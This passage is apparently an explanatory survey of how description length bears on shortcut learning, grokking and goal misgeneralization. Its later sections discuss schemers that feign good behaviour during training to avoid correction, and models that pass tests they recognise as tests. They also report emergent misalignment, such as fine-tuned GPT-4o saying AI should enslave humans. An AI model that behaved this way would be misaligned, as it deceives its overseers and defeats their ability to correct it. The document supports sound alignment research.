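Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, built a case like this from English grammar. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this answer by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which is the correct rule in English. Both rules fit every question in the training set.

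The rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

For each version of the training data, Qin and colleagues trained 50 models that differed only in their random seeds. All of them got every ordinary test question right. On sentences where the rules give different answers, models whose behaviour had settled scored either 100 per cent or zero. Other models' scores on these sentences kept swinging between high and low during training, while their ordinary test accuracy stayed constant.

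Whether the models learned the correct rule depended on a second task, in which they only had to repeat a statement. When the repeated statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, the models strongly favoured the correct rule. Without such statements, none of the 50 models learned it. The repeated statements never showed how to turn a sentence of this kind into a question. But a model that already has to keep track of clauses to repeat statements may be able to reuse that ability to form questions, so the correct rule would add little to the length of its description.

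In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) study shortcuts in models that solve problems step by step. Such a model normally writes all its steps into one long text and can use any part of it. If an intermediate result equals the final answer throughout training, copying that result is simpler than doing the last calculation. They prove that a model can solve every new problem from the training source and still fail when given one of the smaller calculations on its own.

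The experiment compared an ordinary design with a recursive one, which solves each smaller problem in a separate text and passes back only the answer. With enough data, both designs did well on problems like those in training. On slightly longer problems, the ordinary design's accuracy collapsed, while the recursive design stayed accurate. The ordinary model could also have represented the correct rule, but a shorter rule fitted the data too. The recursive design works because it hides irrelevant text, so the model can't use any rule that depends on that text. This amounts to giving those rules an infinite description length.

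### How the preferred rule changes with the amount of data

Most shortcuts fit their training data imperfectly, since a large collection will include a few ducks on lawns. Each exception adds to the cost of using the shortcut, so it becomes less attractive as the data grow. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to predict when a learner will switch from one rule to another. For N training examples, the part of the description length that depends on the rule is

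cost of a rule = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example

The excess is how many more bits per example, on average, the rule's predictions require than the best possible predictions. The total code length includes the bits needed to describe the rule once, plus the excess for every example.

Suppose the bird classifier could use any of three rules. The first is the background shortcut, and the second is the intended rule about anatomy. The third, like the first, exploits the training environment. It includes enough detail to identify which nature reserve a photograph comes from and which birds are common there.

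| Rule | Bits to describe it | Excess bits per example | Cost for 1,000 examples | For 50,000 | For 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 200 | 0.30 | 500 | 15,200 | 300,200 |
| Intended rule | 2,000 | 0.05 | 2,050 | 4,500 | 52,000 |
| Rule that exploits the environment | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The shortcut and the intended rule have the same description length when 200 + 0.30N = 2,000 + 0.05N, which gives N = 1,800 ÷ 0.25 = 7,200. The intended rule and the environment rule have the same description length when 2,000 + 0.05N = 20,000, which gives N = 360,000. The intended rule therefore gives the shortest description only between 7,200 and 360,000 examples.

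With a million examples, the environment rule gives a description less than half as long as the intended rule does, and it better predicts held-out photographs from the same reserves. But what it encodes about those reserves is useless or misleading at a new one. So beyond 360,000 examples, the rule that compresses better performs worse under changed conditions, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

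In general, the switching point is the difference between the rules' lengths divided by the difference between their excess bits per example. Developers can move it by changing the data. If they added enough ducks on lawns to double the shortcut's excess to 0.60 bits, the intended rule would start to give the shorter total code at about 3,300 examples instead of 7,200. If two rules have the same excess, as in the grammar experiment, the longer one gives a longer total code however much data there is.

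Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can help because a pretrained model already contains some of what the intended rule needs. If pretraining shortened the intended rule from 2,000 bits to 500, that rule would need fewer total bits than the shortcut after 1,200 examples. But pretraining could also make the environment easier to recognize. If it shortened the third rule from 20,000 bits to 2,000, the intended rule would stop having the lowest total at 30,000 examples.

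### Testing the prediction with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on pictures of handwritten digits. A network had to classify each digit as below five or not. The researchers coloured the digits red or green and divided the pictures between two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the second the colours were reversed.

In one experiment, three quarters of the pictures came from the first environment. A network could get 75 per cent of the answers right from colour alone, or all of them from the shape of the digit. Encoding a label takes 1 bit without either cue, about 0.81 bits if the colour is known, and zero bits if the shape is known.

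In another experiment, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone could not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited the shape rule to 85 per cent accuracy. They added a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels, down the right edge of each picture. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks. A network that learned all 100 could identify the environment from the watermark and then use the colour to predict the label, even if it had been flipped. This rule predicts the training source perfectly, but it consists mostly of an arbitrary list and doesn't work on a picture with a new watermark.

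To estimate a rule's length, the researchers shuffled the features it ignores, so that a network could learn only that rule, and measured the network's prequential regret. A rule therefore counts as short if a network can learn it from few examples. The researchers also included half-learned versions of each rule, such as one that recognizes only rough shapes.

They then trained ordinary networks on the complete pictures and looked for the dataset size at which the networks switched from relying on one feature to relying on another. They measured reliance by shuffling one feature across the test pictures and recording how far accuracy fell. In the first experiment, networks used colour when they had few pictures and shape when they had many. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as networks began to use the watermarks. Across many versions of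 the task, with varying amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

This result is good evidence that the trade-off between a rule's length and its errors governs what these networks learn. The result is a little less striking than the number makes it seem, because both sides of the comparison come from the same kind of network. The speed at which a network learns each feature on its own predicts which feature it will use when all are available.

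The networks were also very small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the researchers designed the features to be separable. In real photographs, cues overlap and many are only partly reliable. Even with separable features, the networks shifted gradually from one feature to another and used mixtures of features near the switching point, where the theory predicts a sudden change. Each estimate of a rule's length requires training many networks from scratch, so repeating the procedure with a large language model would take too much compute.

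*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in models that learn from examples in their prompts. Early in training, a simple strategy that generalizes has the advantage. Later, a more complex strategy based on memorization can replace it because memorization gives a lower loss on the training data. Wider networks are more likely to memorize because their penalty for complexity is smaller.

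### How a network's complexity changes during training

Measuring a network's weights can add to this evidence by showing whether the network has replaced stored examples with something simpler. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues trained small transformers on clock arithmetic with 113 numbers, a type of task that often produces grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples late in training.

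A file of raw weights is a poor guide to a network's complexity, because much of it is noise left over from the random starting values. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount. They rounded the weights, dropped minor components of the weight matrices, and compressed what remained with bzip2, an ordinary compression program. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

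The measured complexity rose while the networks memorized their training sums and fell as they began to solve new ones. Networks trained without regularization (pressure towards small or simple weights) remained complex and never generalized. When the researchers ran bzip2 on the unsimplified weights, the compressed size hardly changed during training. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) uses a different measure and also finds that complexity falls as networks learn and rises when a network starts to overfit.

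DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity drives grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested this idea in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) using a related quantity, effective rank, which roughly counts the independent directions in which a table of weights acts. They trained 29 transformers that all memorized their training sums within 250 steps but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on new sums. Effective rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy, however late this happened. It fell by about 60 per cent in these networks, and by 15 to 23 per cent in networks that memorized but never generalized.

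Mehendale and Chopra also forced networks to have a low rank from the start. If low rank caused generalization, these networks should have generalized sooner. Limiting the rank of one weight table left the average time to generalization unchanged or increased it, and limiting another prevented 15 of 20 networks from generalizing. They conclude that compression is a sign of grokking and not its cause. A cap on rank is a crude way to make a network simpler, so some other pressure towards simplicity may still help it find the rule, even if most of the measured fall comes afterwards.

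None of these arithmetic tasks included a shortcut that could compete with the intended rule, so falling complexity is a good sign that the network has learned that rule. But a network that learned the unintended rule of moving the first auxiliary verb would presumably become simpler too.

### Compression inside language models

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) measured compression in language models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token as it reads, rather than in the weights. They estimated how much the representations reveal about the preceding text and how much about the text that follows, then divided the second amount by the first. A ratio of 1 means that the model keeps only what helps it predict.

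In OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the representations first gained information about the following text. For most of the remaining training, they lost information about the preceding text and the ratio moved towards 1. The 1-billion-weight version went through the first phase but not the second. Its ratio oscillated and drifted slowly away from 1. The smaller model has less room for its training data, but its representations ended up less well compressed.

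Across 47 open models, the compression ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. Conklin and colleagues also estimated how much information the models' representations contain about which of two answers people prefer, and this had a higher correlation with the scores, 0.76. The preference information predicted how well models follow instructions, but the compression ratio didn't. Training after pretraining could also increase the preference information while barely changing how much information the representations contain about the preceding text. Two models can therefore compress about equally well but retain different information.

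The main estimates treat each token separately, and even the most detailed ones use just four tokens at a time, because longer sequences recur too rarely to measure. So these estimates can't show whether a model has kept a concept that depends on a whole paragraph.

### Whether compression amounts to understanding

The philosopher David Freeborn argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) that compression is "necessary but not sufficient" for understanding. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of the world if it contains a model that tracks real regularities and can use that model to derive reliable predictions. A lookup table doesn't qualify, because it grows with every new example and captures no regularity. Freeborn illustrates degrees of understanding with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had accurate tables of the planets' positions,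 Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from elliptical orbits, and Isaac Newton could derive those orbits from a law of force.

Compressing the training labels isn't enough to show that a model has learned the intended concept, because a classifier can also do this by using backgrounds or textures. Freeborn says that such a system "compresses noise rather than signal", but that seems wrong for the bird classifier. Water in the background predicts the labels of new photographs from the same source, so it meets Freeborn's own standard for a real pattern: it can be described more briefly than the data can be listed, and it predicts better than chance. The shortcut is wrong because the developer also wants the classifier to work on birds photographed on lawns. Freeborn accepts elsewhere that the changes a system should withstand depend on people's interests. A code length contains no information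 about those interests, so it can't show whether a rule is the intended one.

People who argue that compression shows understanding can reasonably reply that large models learn from very diverse data, where a shortcut that works in one setting fails in the next but the intended rule works in all of them. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how this diversity could affect training. The network learns structure shared by many examples and tasks faster than the peculiarities of single examples, because the shared structure changes the weights more often and more consistently.

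To put the reply in bits, suppose the bird photographs come from ten settings, each with its own 200-bit shortcut. A model that relies on shortcuts needs all ten, which takes 2,000 bits, plus some way to recognize the setting. The intended rule also takes 2,000 bits and covers all ten settings. With one setting, the rule needed 7,200 examples to give a shorter total encoding than the shortcut, but with ten it does so from the first example.

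Whether a model learns the intended concept depends on how its training data vary. Qin and colleagues changed the number and kind of sentence structures separately. A greater number of structures led models to adopt a general rule instead of memorizing sentences, but which rule they adopted depended on whether the data contained clauses in the middle of sentences. Without such clauses, models trained on varied data consistently applied the wrong rule. For the same reason, a dataset with a lot of learnable structure, or high epiplexity, may still teach the wrong concept.

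A false rule can also hold throughout the training data. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If training favoured truth because truth is easier to compress, the models should have preferred the correct solutions.

The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates the preference. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 per cent and spreads the other 50 per cent over ten possible errors. The correct answer easily beats each error, although the model has no preference between right and wrong. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible errors together:

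share of correct answer = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P over all possible errors)

A model with no preference between correct and false answers scores 50 per cent. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0 per cent in favour of the correct answers when the errors were random. It scored 48.8 per cent when all the errors of one type followed the same false rule, slightly below 50 because the false answers were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3 billion weights showed the same contrast. There was one exception, in which the model preferred the correct answers over a false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem. Krestnikov has no measurements that explain this exception.

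Krestnikov had earlier claimed that models reject false rules more strongly when the rules take longer to describe, but withdrew the claim when the better measure showed no such trend. Rejection depended instead on whether a model could predict the errors. These were small models trained on artificial problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models. The experiments only partly support the reply, because compressing diverse data helps a model reject errors that follow no pattern but does little to make it reject a mistake that is consistent across the data.

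### Tests that separate the rules

To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers have to test it on inputs for which the candidate rules give different answers. Suppose that in a version of the digit task colour matches the label in 99 per cent of pictures and shape matches it in all of them. A network that uses only one of these features would get the following results:

| Test pictures | Network that uses colour | Network that uses shape |
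|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the same source | 99% | 100% |
| Colours shuffled between pictures | 50% | 100% |
| Shapes shuffled between pictures | 99% | 50% |
| Only pictures where colour and shape disagree | 0% | 100% |

The two networks are almost indistinguishable on ordinary pictures. Shuffling breaks the link between one feature and the label without changing the others. Marty and colleagues also built test sets in which only one feature was related to the label, so a network could score above chance only by using that feature.

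Results from shuffling can mislead when features work together. In the watermark experiment, a network needs both the watermark and the colour to predict the label. Shuffling either one reduces its accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, so the two losses are not separate contributions. Shuffling can also understate a feature's importance when another feature duplicates it. If a classifier can identify a duck from either its beak or its feet, shuffling only the beaks may have little effect, so the tester has to shuffle both.

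Shuffling also requires features that someone can change separately. It is easy to recolour a digit and possible to paste a bird onto a new background, but much harder to change how sincere a letter is without changing anything else.

Freeborn proposes a more general test, which is to change things that shouldn't affect the answer and check that the model's prediction stays the same. People have to decide beforehand which changes shouldn't matter. A classifier that labels every photograph "land bird" would pass this test, so the tester also needs changes that should alter the answer, such as replacing a duck with a pigeon but keeping the pond.

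For more abstract concepts, researchers can look at how a model extends what it knows to a new question. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with a model that predicted planets' paths very accurately. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same paths, but only Newton's law gives the force on a planet. The researchers gave the model a little information about forces and had it predict others. Its predictions followed a nonsensical force law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with up to 20 billion tokens of training data, and investigates why.

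A result like this is strong evidence that the model doesn't readily use the intended law, though posing the question differently might reveal more of what it learned, just as a longer prompt can extract more of a stored book. Success on a test rules out only the shortcuts that somebody thought of, and only for the model tested. With the same mixed training data, some of Qin and colleagues' models learned the correct grammar rule and others the wrong one, depending on the random seed, so a developer who retrains a model has to run the tests again.

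## Predicting how learned goals carry over to new situations

A classifier that has learned the wrong concept gives wrong answers, but a system that takes actions, such as playing a game or editing a company's code, can do more harm because it may use all its skill to bring about something its developers didn't intend. The last step of the argument from compression depends on this not happening.

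A goal here means whatever a system's behaviour keeps bringing about when conditions change. A delivery robot has the goal of reaching a certain door if it takes another street there when its usual one is closed. If it keeps driving at the barrier instead, it only has a habit of following that route. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar definition, which doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

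### How few bits separate one goal from another

Suppose a model already has concepts for a million outcomes it could pursue. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. A model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits about its training data by Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity, so the choice of goal would take less than a billionth of that. Two models could pursue opposite goals and still have the same file size and data-to-weights ratio.

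The code length of the training data doesn't help either if both goals lead to the same actions throughout training, as with the two rules for forming English questions.

Compression can help identify a goal if researchers apply it to behaviour in new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) encoded paths through a small maze in two ways. One code assumes the path heads for some square, and the other assumes it follows an arbitrary rule for which way to move from each square. The values below are negative logarithms of probabilities, like code lengths.

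| Path in the changed maze | Cost as pursuit of a goal | Cost as an arbitrary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck | 72 | 69 |

The description of the path to the target's old position is much shorter if it treats the agent as pursuing a goal, even though the goal is the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

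### The coin experiment

Langosco and colleagues also gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for an unintended goal. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The levels vary, so memorizing a route doesn't help. A neural network learned the game by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other rewards. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

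The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still handled enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A program that made random rightward moves, sometimes jumping or dropping, got it in 55.50 per cent by running into it.

To test whether the network was heading for the wall or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward during training gave its highest estimates for positions at the wall. The same rewards had produced two different substitutes for the intended goal, going right in the part that chooses actions and reaching the wall in the part that estimates reward.

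Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Those levels are evidence against the rule of going right, just as pictures of ducks on lawns are evidence against the background shortcut.

A network can learn a substitute goal, or proxy, even when the training data contain evidence against it. In another of the group's games, the network earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes where keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Keys come up more often than opened chests, so pursuing them may be easier to learn.

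Shah and colleagues found similar failures in systems that nobody had designed to show them. One network learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the network followed the new partner and did far worse than random movement, even though it could observe its penalties. Language models can fail in a similar way without any further training. Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, was given a prompt with ten examples of asking a user for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknown numbers, it still asked, "What's 6?"

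Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples don't establish how common it is. The concept also doesn't predict which goal a system will learn. Both sides of the debate about advanced AI have used simplicity to make that prediction.

### Two arguments from simplicity

The hopeful argument builds on a proposal by the alignment researcher John Wentworth that the world contains "natural abstractions", summaries so useful for prediction that people and AI systems will both arrive at them. If a pretrained model already has a concept of honesty, training it to be honest might take only a 20-bit pointer to that concept. Imitating honesty with a list of special cases would take far more bits. Training that favours short descriptions would then lead the model to learn honesty as people understand it, which Wentworth calls "alignment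 by default".

One argument for concern is that pretraining also lets proxy goals be specified in few bits. A model that has a concept of honesty probably also has a concept of what a human rater will approve of, and specifying approval as the goal may take no more bits than specifying honesty. If raters sometimes approve of pleasant falsehoods, approval fits the training data better than honesty does.

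Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training may favour a simpler, misaligned solution even when the intended one fits the data better. They use a result from Bayesian statistics, in which each possible setting of the weights gains or loses probability as data come in. Leaving out smaller terms,

ln(probability of simple solution ÷ probability of intended solution) ≈ Δλ × ln n − n × Δloss

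Here n is the number of training examples, Δλ is how much more complex the intended solution is, and Δloss is how much better it predicts each example. If Δλ is 100 and Δloss is 0.001, the simpler solution is more probable until n reaches about 1.4 million.

If the two solutions agree on all the training data, Δloss is zero and the simple solution becomes more probable as n grows. With a complexity difference of just 1, a million examples make it about a million times as probable as the intended one. More data of the same kind therefore makes the problem worse. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, much as the formula suggests.

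Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has developed a more alarming version. Suppose a system has some long-term goal of its own and understands that its developers will change it or shut it down if it misbehaves. It then has a reason to behave well during training, whatever its goal is. Its weights don't need to describe what the developers want, because it can work that out when needed. Training could therefore select what researchers call a schemer, in this case a system that only feigns good behaviour and whose own goal takes very little information to describe.

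### Replies to the simplicity arguments

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith takes the risk of schemers seriously but finds this argument fairly weak, partly because the benefits of a simpler goal seem "quite small". Whether 20 bits is small depends on how training works. It is a negligible share of the weights' capacity, so a model with spare capacity would gain almost nothing by saving it. But if training picks solutions with probability proportional to 2^−L, where L is the length in bits, a goal that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times as likely. Nobody has shown that the training of large models follows such a rule closely enough for differences of this size to matter.

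Carlsmith relies more on a counting argument. Many goals would give a system a reason to fake good behaviour, but only a few would make it value good behaviour for its own sake. So unless training specifically favours those few, it will probably produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Far more networks fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, yet training usually finds one that fits both. Counting possibilities gives a probability only if they are equally likely, and there is no good reason to assume that here. Critics answer that developers avoid overfitting because they spent years finding methods that prevent it, but have no comparable experience with scheming.

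If training favors shorter goals, the chance that it produces a schemer depends on the lengths of the possible goals as well as their number. Suppose training picks goals in proportion to 2^−L, where L is a goal's length in bits, and that the intended goal takes 15 bits and each scheming goal takes 30. With about a thousand scheming goals (2¹⁰), their combined weight is 2¹⁰ × 2^−30 = 2^−20, so the intended goal, with a weight of 2^−15, is 32 times as likely as all of them together. With about a million (2²⁰), their combined weight rises to 2^−10, and a schemer is 32 times as likely as a model with the intended goal. Nobody has measured the actual lengths, so this calculation can't yet show which outcome is more likely.

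Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal separate from its behaviour. If they are right, it is misleading to picture a model selecting one goal from a list of a million, and any calculation based on that picture is misleading too, including the one with the hopeful result. The behavioural definition would still apply, since it only describes what a system does.

Both simplicity arguments also face the objection that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But that program could easily be thousands of bits long, while the goals' descriptions may differ by only 20 bits, so the choice of language could determine which goal counts as simpler.

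Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments illustrate the difficulty. They trained a network to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. No one could have predicted this from the English descriptions, because "yellow" and "line" are each one word. The choice depends on which feature is easier for that particular network to learn.

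### Narrow training with broad effects

Since 2025, researchers have had a much better test case than arcade games. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment on the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. It also gave harmful answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, and the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same kind of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

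Description length offers an explanation. "Be harmful" and "be harmful when writing code" fit the 6,000 examples equally well, but the narrow rule takes more bits because it contains an extra condition. In a control experiment that also fits this explanation, the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, and the same answers didn't cause broad misalignment. A model that already follows requests can produce those answers without becoming harmful.

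But people worked out this explanation after seeing the result. According to the abstract of Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. The same principle could also have supported the opposite prediction, because GPT-4o already behaved well on tasks other than programming, and leaving that behaviour alone would seem to take no bits. To choose between the predictions, someone would have had to measure which change was smaller for that model.

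Soligo, Turner and colleagues later found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training also penalizes changes to its answers on other subjects. But the general solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a given size of change to the weights, and more stable, as small disturbances to the weights harmed it less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate varied during training. Their conference abstract reports that none of the 29 schedules they tested gave better broad behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, but they used only one model and one dataset.

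This is the best evidence that simplicity helps explain the broad effect, because it comes from measuring the two solutions instead of comparing English phrases. Still, the size of a weight change is not the same as the number of bits needed to describe it.

A few bits are enough to cause the effect. Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, which changes a table of weights by adding the product of one column and one row. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter has 10,000 trainable weights. At the 2.0 to 3.4 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured for adapters, it could hold at most about 34,000 bits. A change of that size wouldn't noticeably affect any compression ratio for the whole model.

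Harmless-looking data can also have broad effects. Betley and other colleagues, in work on "weird generalization", trained models on narrow behaviour that then spread to other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of misalignment after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and after training on facts that were innocuous one by one but together implied a certain persona. A persona can be a very short description of the training data. If 50 answers each take 5 bits more than usual to encode, listing them takes 250 extra bits. If they all fit one character among a million the model knows, naming that character takes about 20 bits and makes all 50 answers predictable. The model may then copy the character in ways that were not in the training data.

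Emergent misalignment is only indirect evidence about goals. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse harmful behaviour that, unlike goal misgeneralization, isn't directed at a goal. It shows that a small change can affect behaviour far beyond the training examples, but not that a model will pursue one outcome consistently across new situations.

### What has predicted how far behaviour spreads

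By late 2026, researchers could partly predict how broad the effect would be, mostly without using description length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a model's representation of each test question, taken before fine-tuning, was from its average representation of the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was to that average, the more harmful the answers became. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. This figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from groups of up to 20 questions and from the layer of each model that gave the best result.

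Li and colleagues also rewrote the fine-tuning data in a different format, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code with the same content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. The phrase "be harmful" describes both versions equally well, so its length in English can't explain the reduction.

How widely a learned behaviour carries over also depends on the context in which it was trained. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, mention a chatbot that learned creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and began to bring up goblins in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including mentions of goblins, under 15 standing instructions. A behaviour tended to stay more confined to its training context when that context moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation between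 the two was 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, come closest to testing simplicity directly. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, then measured how often the models did so on other subjects. After a transformation that spreads out rates near 0 and 100 per cent, the results for each pair of subjects lay close to a single line, with an R² of at least 0.9 in 14 cases. When they used the line to predict the results of a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe answers.

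In the Qwen model for which Mukherjee and colleagues report these comparisons, neither weight decay nor low-rank adapters changed the slope of the line for unsafe answers by more than 0.13. Both push training towards simpler changes, so they might be expected to affect how far a behaviour spreads. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope by a median of 0.28. These results don't refute the simplicity argument, because weight decay and low-rank adapters are crude ways to shorten a description. They do show that making training changes simpler in general is not a reliable way to control how far they spread.

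Models also differ widely in how much bad behaviour they pick up from fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured the average increase in eight kinds of bad behaviour, as a share of the largest increase possible. This share ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen's score may be low because the adapter couldn't change a major part of that model. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also warns that such effects can depend on superficial properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length.

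Domingues and colleagues write that the reason narrow data have such broad effects "remains contested". Description length predicts that adding examples on which two goals disagree can change which one a system learns, and the improvement from moving a few coins fits that prediction. Marty and colleagues used description length to predict when small networks would switch between rules. But the language model studies covered here did not calculate the length of each candidate rule before training to predict which one the model would learn.

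### Measurements that would help

To make such a prediction, researchers could measure how many bits a particular model needs to learn each candidate goal. Suppose an assistant's candidate goals are telling users the truth and winning their approval. The researchers write 500 yes-or-no questions about situations in which these goals require opposite actions. They label the questions once according to truth and once according to approval, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each set of labels, and calculate each set's prequential code length.

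If the original model gives the truthful answer a probability of 90 per cent, the first label takes 0.15 bits to encode in the truth set and 3.3 bits in the approval set. Suppose the totals are 60 bits for truth and 240 for approval, compared with 500 for guessing. Teaching truth to this model with this training method then takes 180 fewer bits than teaching approval. This gives a testable prediction that a fresh copy, trained only on examples where truth and approval agree, should choose truth when they conflict. Excess description length would improve the comparison by subtracting what the trained copies still can't predict.

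The questions should have the same format in both sets, because learning a format also takes bits. Researchers would also need to repeat the measurement after each stage of training. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins with no special instructions, then taught it the same habit under particular instructions. The effect of the later training was far less confined to those instructions. The gap between the rate of goblin mentions under the training instructions and under others fell from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8.

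Researchers also have to check the prediction against behaviour in situations where the goals lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin and opening the wall. A schemer could defeat both measurements. If it already gives truthful answers to avoid correction, it needs hardly any bits to learn the truthful labels. It would also pass every behavioural test it recognized as a test. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest examining a model's internal computation as well as its output, though they note that training might then produce a model that deceives those methods too.
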